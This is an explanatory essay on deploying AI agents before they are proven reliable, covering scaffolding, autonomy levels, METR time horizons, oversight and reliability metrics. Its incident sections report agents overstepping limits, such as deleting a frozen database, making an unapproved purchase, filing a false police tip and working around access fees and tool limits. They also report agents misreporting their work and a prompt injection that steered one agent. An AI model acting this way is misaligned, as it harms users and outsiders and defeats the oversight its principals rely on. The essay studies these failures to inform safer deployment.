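# Deploying AI agents before they are proven reliable: staged rollout, human oversight and warning labels

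## What AI agents are and how much they already do alone

An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools toward a goal that a person sets. Companies and consumers already use agents to send email, change code, buy goods and issue refunds, although nobody has shown how often, or how badly, a given agent fails at a given job. The company that builds an agent or its model is the developer, the organisation that puts the agent to work is the deployer, and the person who gives it tasks is the user.

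Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes systems as more or less "agentic" rather than setting a cutoff. Its criteria are how complex a system's goals and surroundings are, how much it plans for itself, and whether it acts directly or only recommends. The last of these matters most to a deployer, because when a chatbot only gives advice, a person still decides whether to act on it.

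### From a complaint to a payment

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in another program, usually a simple one, which Toner and colleagues call scaffolding. This scaffolding feeds prompts to the model and converts its output into commands that other software can run.

Suppose an online shoe shop deploys an agent to handle complaints, and a customer writes that a pair of boots arrived with a split sole and asks for a refund. The scaffolding assembles a block of text containing the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools (look up an order, read the returns policy, issue a refund, write to the customer). The model uses this text to generate a line naming the order-lookup tool and the customer's email address. The line has no effect outside the model until the scaffolding recognises it as a request,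 queries the shop's database and adds the result to the block: one pair of boots, $84, delivered six days ago.

Then the scaffolding runs the model again on the longer text. This time the model outputs a request for the returns policy, and the scaffolding fetches it. On the third pass the model outputs a request to refund $84 on that order. The scaffolding sends the request to the payment company, and the money leaves the shop's account. The scaffolding adds the confirmation to the text, the model drafts a short note to the customer, and the scaffolding sends it. The cycle ends because the model's output contains no further tool request.

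The model only proposes actions and the scaffolding carries them out, so a deployer can set limits in the scaffolding, such as a ceiling of $100 per refund, that hold whatever the model proposes. The cycle can also make a mistake more serious. A chatbot that misreads an order number gives the customer a wrong answer, but when an agent does so on its first pass, the wrong record enters the text and every later step builds on it, including the payment.

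### Capability, reliability and who has the last word

At their May 2024 workshop, Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, D.C. The agent got both the book and the branch wrong. In earlier attempts, it had once picked the right book but the wrong branch, and once got both right. The agent was therefore capable of reserving a library book, since capability means what an agent can do at least some of the time. But it lacked reliability, which is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent does what it can do, and which has to be measured separately.

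Agents are less likely to finish long tasks correctly, because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a five-step refund correctly about 95% of the time but a fifty-step job only about 60% of the time. These figures are a rough guide, since real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors, but they show how an agent that rarely gets a step wrong can still often fail at a long task.

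Models have improved greatly since that library test, but the distinction still matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. The six included the two top models on Epoch's own index of AI capability, but none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

An unreliable agent can still be useful if somebody checks its work before anything takes effect. This is called assistance. The shop's agent looks up the order, reads the policy and prepares the refund, and a clerk reads the proposal and approves it. Under automation, the agent's action is final. The model, the tools and the customer's complaint may be the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the scaffolding sends the third-pass request to the payment company or to a clerk's screen.

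### Five levels of autonomy

Many arrangements are possible between a tool that waits for orders and one that nobody can interrupt. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) sort them by the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to run without its user, and they treat it as a choice separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. To show that developers can make this choice freely, the paper takes one agent with a fixed model and tools, gives it a single request for a research report on generative AI use in the United States, and varies only the user's role.

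| Level | User's role | How the research report comes about | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Full: the agent carries out nothing without the user's say |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan; the agent reads the literature while the user analyses data | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
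| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, hits a dead end or reaches a consequential action | The user approves or refuses, and can list in advance which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and works around obstacles | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

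Agents at levels 3 and 4 can look alike because both stop to ask questions. A level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks only for confirmation. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits work with many small, low-stakes decisions, but they worry that users will gradually start approving whatever the agent presents. They concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they see a place for it in closed test environments and where the material is so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

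The refund example complicates a scale based on the user. The customer is the agent's user because the customer gives it the task. But no shop would let customers approve their own refunds, so a clerk who works for the deployer does it. Anyone applying the levels to a business has to identify who holds each role as well as which level the agent has reached.

Feng and colleagues also propose finding an agent's level by experiment. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it misses a chosen pass mark, a standby user begins to approve and refuse actions, then offers advice, then shares the work, until the agent passes. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate, and the certificate would lapse if the developer added a new tool or moved the agent to a new setting.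 On this view, a level depends on the agent's tools and setting as well as its model. The shop's agent, for example, would need a new assessment if it gained the power to change a customer's address.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, ranks systems by how much the model controls the running of the program. At the lowest level, the model has no influence. At higher levels it chooses tools and decides when to continue, and at the highest it writes and executes new code. The shop's agent would score the same on this scale with or without the clerk.

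### From previews to ordinary tools

The current wave of agents began in 2023 with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, open-source projects that put scaffolding around a language model and gave it a goal. According to an October 2024 workshop report by Toner and colleagues, such agents got stuck far more often than they succeeded. In May 2024 Microsoft promised tools that would "act as independent agents", and Google previewed an agent that would return a pair of shoes by finding the receipt in the user's email, filling out the form and scheduling a pickup. Products already on sale could write code or order food, but Toner and colleagues considered them proofs of concept. They concluded that agents were "not particularly useful today" and that wide adoption would need further advances.

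By mid-2025, Feng and colleagues could list OpenAI's Operator, Cognition's Devin and Google's Deep Research as released products. By late 2026, agents had become routine in software work. For example, ErnestScribbler (2026) notes at the top of *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a statistical re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, that AI wrote practically all of its code.

### What a time horizon of 12 hours means

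METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how large a task an agent can finish alone. Its yardstick is the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. METR then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t* is

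p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

In March 2025 the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, was about 50 minutes. A year later it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, 2026, gives public models a harder test. METR added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT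 Technology Review. METR's original plot had shown horizons doubling every four months.

The 12 hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, and an agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster. That person is more like a new hire than a colleague who knows the firm. A long horizon does not mean that an agent can keep doing repetitive work for a long time, because a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

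The 50% figure matters even more to a deployer, because few businesses could accept an agent that fails half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, *h*/4^(1/b), and 99% of the time, *h*/99^(1/b). If *b* is 1, a round value chosen for illustration, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of about 7 minutes.

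METR publishes 80% time horizons but not 99% ones. Measuring those would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could swing the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A 7-minute figure falls within this range, where human completion time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI.

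A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer can depend on the agent for jobs in the first group, but can't tell from the average which group a job is in.

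The exact horizons are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour horizon that Cotra reported was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older set of tasks had too few long ones. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human task times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The speed of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

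How far the level carries over to everyday work is in dispute. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models still reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to do and to check.

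Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon that OpenAI's internal data support (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon that Google's support (about 9 minutes). The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction, not METR's own measurement, and critics have questioned the index behind it, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, and agents do worse at it. A refund takes a clerk a few minutes, well within any of these horizons at 50% success, but only a record of actual refunds can show whether an agent gets one in ten wrong or one in ten thousand.

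### Staged rollout, human oversight and warning labels

A deployer who goes ahead without such a record can build one through a staged rollout, which gives the agent more users, tasks or permissions in steps, each depending on evidence from the last. The shoe shop might let its agent refund up to $20 at first, and raise the limit only after the agent passes a gate, meaning a condition set in advance, such as fewer than one wrong payment in a thousand. This works only if somebody finds the wrong payments, and customers who are refunded too much have little reason to report it.

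Human oversight can require a person to approve certain riskier actions before the agent completes them, an arrangement called having a human in the loop. The person receives an approval prompt, a message asking whether to allow the action. The protection depends on how carefully the person considers each request, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

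A warning label is a short, prominent statement of an agent's limits, shown where and when someone decides whether to use the agent. It informs the person without changing the agent. Pattie Maes, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, predicted in 1995 that people would ask who is responsible when an agent buys something they did not want. When Rogers interviewed her again decades later, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she described a misplaced confidence that leads users to trust AI tools when they should not. A label has to overcome that confidence when the user most wants the job done.

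## How agents have failed in use and in testing

Customers and developers have both reported agents doing things that nobody wanted. The customers lost their own data or money and noticed quickly. In developers' tests, agents' actions have reached outsiders who did not know a test was under way, including a police department.

### Replit: a database deleted during a freeze

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days building an application with it, posting about it as he went. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) reported that a written directive also required the agent to show every proposed change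 before making it. The project was under a code freeze, which barred any changes to the live system.

The agent ran commands that wiped the live database anyway. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin's July 18 post describes the deletion as the end of the previous day's work, so he found out quickly. He said the agent had also produced false reports and invented user data.

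The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The technology blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes. Without that saved state, the deletion would have been irreversible, meaning that nobody could have undone it with reasonable effort or expense.

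The freeze evidently left the agent able to change the database. If the agent had held a password only for a test copy, the same commands would have destroyed nothing of value. Replit later made a similar change. According to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, its chief executive apologised, and the company began separating databases and making rollback safer.

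### Operator: a purchase without confirmation

OpenAI's Operator controls a web browser by reading screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. In 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his address and his logins for grocery delivery services to do the search, so he provided them.

Fowler had asked Operator only to compare egg prices, but it bought the eggs. The order, placed through the delivery service Instacart, came to $31.43, according to *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported AI failures. OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask for confirmation before any purchase. Under Feng and colleagues' five levels, Fowler expected to be an approver but became an observer for this payment.

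Fowler noticed the purchase himself and told OpenAI, which acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake. In a statement printed by The Washington Post, OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording suggests that the confirmation depended at least partly on the model's output and had failed to appear before. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

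When OpenAI launched Operator, it described a second protection in which the agent hands control back to the user when it gets stuck. That could not help here because the purchase went through without technical problems. A rule in the scaffolding that held every checkout for approval would have stopped the purchase, and so would a grocery account with no stored payment card.

### OpenClaw: an instruction that may have dropped out

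Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a Mac mini, to manage her email. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". For weeks the agent did well on a test inbox where little was at stake.

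Then Yue connected the agent to her much larger main inbox, and it deleted more than 200 emails. She saw this happening but could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer.

The most likely explanation involves context compaction, in which the scaffolding replaces older text with a shorter summary. It does this when the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, is nearly full, and a large inbox fills it quickly. If the summary leaves out the order to wait, the model generates its next request from text that describes an email clean-up and contains no ban on deleting anything.

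The Windows Central article *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives this account, but Yue was less sure of it. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wrote that she might have missed one.

If compaction was the cause, the weeks of success on a small test inbox were weak evidence that the agent would work on the larger real one, because the small inbox would rarely have filled the context window. Whatever the cause, letting the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have prevented the loss. A stop button that worked from Yue's phone would have limited the loss.

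### Claude: real forms sent during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes what the company's Claude models did on other organisations' websites. It sorts the actions into four categories:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
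- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool that fetches web pages.

Most of the public attention went to the agent's form submissions. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not ban submitting forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length.

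One of the random pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

During a test, Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip through a website's form. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had gone no further. A rule against submitting any form would have prevented the tip, as would running the test on saved copies of web pages.

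Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that they did so after practice environments failed to load. This appears to be the case Fortune described, in which a model submitted forms on a government site instead of stopping before submission. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. Officials had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them. The agents would have sent nothing if the test had ended as soon as the practice site failed to load.

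Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. In one example, which happened during ordinary work and not a test, a model was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The police tip does not fit this pattern, and Anthropic says Claude was only producing sample content in that case.

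Anthropic believes the cases it has identified so far "had minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September. The known outcomes support this, since no investigator followed up the tip and no official acted on the visa forms. But the tip did no harm partly because it was marked as spam, which was not Anthropic's doing. The police also objected to a machine presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a killing.

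Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in testing. Blocking known cases is a minimum requirement for such tools and only weak evidence that they will block new ones. Anthropic acknowledges that training models to behave well is not yet enough by itself.

Test failures like these cannot be treated as equivalent to failures in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. In the tests, agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles partway through long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use.

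The researchers, who published through OpenAI, think that a model's guess about the purpose of a test may explain the gap. Telling an agent only that it was being tested did not significantly change its results, but telling it the test's purpose changed them substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. A deployer who relies on the failure rate from a developer's safety tests may therefore overestimate how often the agent will fail at work, by an amount that will vary between models.

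### Four causes

Some failures are plain errors in work the agent was authorized to do. One agent reserved a book at the wrong library branch, and Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The police tip was mostly this kind of error too, because nothing in the instructions prohibited sending the form. Better instructions would have helped, but whoever writes them has to think of each harmful action in advance, and even Anthropic's fairly long list of bans had a gap.

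An agent exceeds its authority when it does something that its user or deployer ruled out or never granted. Replit's agent did this when it changed a frozen database, and Operator did it when it bought something it had only been asked to search for. The visa applications and the unpaid database query are also examples. Making an agent better at its task does not fix this problem and can make it worse, because a more capable agent can find more ways around an obstacle.

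The agent that deleted Yue's email had probably lost an instruction. The result looks the same as when an agent exceeds its authority, but an engineer can often tell the two apart by checking the text that the model processed just before the harmful action. If the instruction was still there, the model failed to follow it. If it was missing, the fault lies in the scaffolding, and the developer can fix it by adding the instruction again on every pass. Lemkin's account doesn't make clear which happened at Replit.

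In a prompt injection, the agent mistakes text in a web page, email or file for an instruction. None of the four cases involved one, but security researcher Johann Rehberger found that text planted on web pages could steer Operator (Willison, 2025). Operator asked for confirmation before submitting information, but Rehberger found that this did not cover every way a page can send data. An attacker chooses the harmful action and can keep trying until something works, so a long record without trouble is less reassuring for prompt injections than for ordinary errors.

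An agent's explanation of a failure is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Newspapers repeated both phrases, but a language model generates such sentences in reply to an angry question, and they are not a record of what produced the command. The agent was also wrong about whether the deletion could be rolled back.

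Finding the cause of a failure matters most for repairs. Software that blocked the harmful action, regardless of the model's output, would have prevented the harm in all four cases. The shoe shop's $100 limit on refunds works this way. However, an agent that cannot delete email or place an order is also less useful.

### How long failures went unnoticed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) described the incident as a crisis for OpenAI's reputation. Willison (2026) noted that the disclosure of the break-in led Anthropic to check the logs of its own cybersecurity tests, where it found three incidents it had missed. The earliest dated from April.

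| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's email deletion | February 2026 | The user | Seen as it happened |
| Replit's database deletion | July 2025 | The user | About a day at most |
| Operator's purchase | 2025 | The user | No later than the delivery of the eggs |
| Claude's police tip | July 18, 2026 | Anthropic | 72 days |
| Claude's visa applications | May and August 2026 | Anthropic | Officials heard in early October, at least four months after the first |
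| Claude's cybersecurity tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest |

The three users noticed quickly because the loss was their own and they were following the work. Nobody was waiting for the result of Claude's visit to the police website, and the people who received the tip had no reason to suspect that an AI had sent it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Bot Mutiny. The company told the police on October 7 according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), but on October 8 according to Anthropic's report. The police department called the delay unacceptable.

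A delay matters because an agent can repeat its mistake in the meantime. The expected number of bad actions before anyone notices is roughly

N = r × v × d

where *r* is the share of actions that go wrong, *v* is the number of actions per day and *d* is the number of days until discovery. Suppose the shoe shop's agent handles 500 refunds a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. If the shop checks its payments every evening, it will find a wrong one every second day on average. With a 72-day delay like Anthropic's, it would make 36 wrong payments first, and at $84 each they would cost about $3,000.

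### The limits of incident reports

All these cases show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times the agent could have failed in that way. Lemkin's posts describe one deleted database, but not how many Replit projects ran that week without trouble, so the product could fail once in a hundred projects or once in a million.

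Some failure rates are available. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the AI oversight lab Transluce and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. In one example of overselling, an agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests.

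The second rate is several hundred times the first, but the two rates measure different kinds of failure. Anthropic looked for intrusions into real organisations, which are rare and serious, while Zhang looked for something much milder. The difference therefore does not show that agents behave worse with customers than in tests.

Reports also over-represent failures that are dramatic and quickly visible. Fowler had a newspaper column and Lemkin had an audience of software founders. Yue had a fairly small following, according to Fortune (2026), but an AI safety director losing control of an AI agent is newsworthy. An office manager whose agent files invoices in the wrong folder has no such audience and may not notice the mistake. A deployer who prepares only for the published kinds of failure will miss slow, mundane errors that may do more harm in total.

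Companies also choose which failures to report. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, set out a voluntary reporting process and came with six reports covering the previous six months. In May 2026, Google's Gemini used guesswork to get into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge. Google said the model had stopped each time.

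Conrad Stosz of Transluce welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but argued that it showed the need for independent checks. The White House responded by demanding that AI companies report such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). For now, a developer that publishes many incidents may be looking harder for them than its competitors are, so a deployer should not treat a short list as evidence of a safer product.

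Databases can describe the same event differently, even a well-known one. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, states that the agent deleted hundreds of Yue's emails. A headline on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page states that the agent "reportedly tried to" delete them. Anyone who adds up entries from several databases has to check for duplicates and then decide which version of each event to count.

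### The limits of vendor surveys

A survey of firms may seem to solve the problem, because the pollster knows how many firms answered. But the result is a share of firms, and a firm with many agents has many chances to see one misbehave. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a firm with *n* agents has at least one incident is then

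P = 1 − 0.99^n

which is about 10% for a firm with ten agents and 63% for a firm with a hundred. A headline announcing that most firms have had a "rogue" agent would be true of the larger firms, even though 99 of every 100 agents caused no incident all year.

Such a figure is even harder to interpret because managers may define "rogue" differently. One may count a badly worded email, while another counts only something as serious as a deleted database. Managers also cannot report incidents that nobody at the firm has found, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip in its own records.

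These problems would affect even a neutral pollster. A company that sells tools for supervising agents also gains from an alarming result, and when it pays for the survey, it can influence the questions and choose which answers to publicise. Its figures may still be accurate. To use them, a deployer would need to know the exact question, how the pollster recruited respondents and how many agents each firm runs. Even then, the deployer would learn only how many firms remember an incident, not how often an agent fails at a given job.

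## Measuring an agent's reliability before it acts alone

A deployer can measure how often an agent fails at a given job by giving it that job many times, in conditions close to real use, and counting the failures. Most published tests run each task only once, in a fixed setting, and report the share of tasks the agent completed, which measures capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out what else a test should measure to assess reliability, and reports the results of such a test on 15 models.

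### Four dimensions and twelve measures

The Princeton University researchers began with industries that have decades of practice in preventing dangerous failures, including aviation, nuclear power and car making. Engineers in these industries all ask the same four questions about a system. The researchers turned these questions into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
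|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity where it broke one |

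The robustness measures are ratios. If the shoe shop's agent handles 80 of 100 complaints correctly on a normal day and 72 of 100 when its tools keep failing, its robustness score for tool faults is 72/80, or 0.9.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. An agent that reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred refunds should get about 80 right. Discrimination measures whether the agent reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every refund and gets 90% right has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a clerk find the 10% it got wrong. The Brier score, which combines the two, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result.

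Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask an agent for refunds, cancellations and booking changes. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the team used only the other 26. Wrong answer keys distort the measured success rate and make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

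Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. They then varied the conditions:

- A language model reworded each instruction in five ways.
- Tools failed on purpose with a probability of 20%.
- Data arrived under different names and in different formats.

After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules. The shop could run a similar test on old complaints whose right answers it already knows.

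### Scoring consistency

For outcome consistency, the researchers calculate the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at each task, *p*, and average a simple function of it over all the tasks:

C = average of (2p − 1)²

If the agent succeeds in all five runs, *p* is 1 and the task scores 1. If it succeeds in four, *p* is 0.8, 2*p* − 1 is 0.6, and the task scores 0.36. Three successes give a score of 0.04.

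The steep drop comes from the variance, a standard measure of how much results differ between runs. If each run either succeeds, with probability *p*, or fails, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the variance to that peak. When an agent succeeds four times in five, the variance is 0.16, already 64% of the maximum.

An agent that fails all five times also scores 1 for consistency, because the formula measures repeatability, not success, so a deployer has to read it alongside the success rate. In customer service, low consistency is a problem in itself. If an agent approves the same refund request in three runs and refuses it in two, customers with identical claims will get different answers.

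Five runs per task are enough to compare models across many tasks, but too few to judge an agent on a single task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed on all five runs, and so earn a perfect score, 59% of the time. Small samples also inflate the average score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2.

### Why safety stays out of the average

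Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score but report safety separately. They give each broken rule a severity weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

Suppose the shop's agent behaves perfectly on 99% of refunds and does the worst thing possible on the other 1%. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Averaging in that score would probably raise the agent's overall grade, even though an agent handling 500 refunds a day would seriously harm five customers daily. The researchers instead treat safety as a hard limit, so good marks elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it.

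Even on its own, the safety score leaves out information a deployer needs. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, so the shop has to read the list of violations to tell the two agents apart.

### What has improved since 2024

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more regular than GAIA's open-ended research tasks.

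Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. The newest models also broke far fewer rules, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on the airline tasks, a concern for a shop that wants an agent to issue payments.

Consistency hardly improved. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models have more ways of approaching a task, so their runs differ more. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The shop therefore could not assume its agent would flag refunds it was about to get wrong.

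Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many performed poorly when the same request was reworded. Customers word their complaints differently, so the shop would need to include many phrasings in its test.

The study's two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers used only one kind of scaffolding for each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in a product. The newest models in the study, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

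### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because current agents are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always reported full confidence.

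The objection partly holds even when accuracy is below 100%. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with average success rate *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². That minimum rises from 0.36 at 80% accuracy to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so a sufficiently accurate agent must also be consistent.

At 80%, though, two agents can score very differently. One might solve the same 80 of 100 complaints every time and score 1, while another has an 80% chance of solving each one and scores 0.36. The shop can learn which complaints the first agent fails to solve and send those to a clerk, but it cannot do that with the second, which might fail on any complaint.

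Accuracy doesn't measure how bad an agent's failures are. Of two agents that handle 99% of complaints correctly, one might leave the rest unanswered while the other sends money to strangers. There is a good case that measuring consistency separately is redundant when accuracy is very high, but safety needs its own measure at any accuracy below 100%.

### How many clean runs a deployer needs

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps has about a 60% chance of finishing a job with 50 independent steps, and about a 37% chance with 100. To finish the 100-step job 99% of the time, it could average no more than about one error per 10,000 steps.

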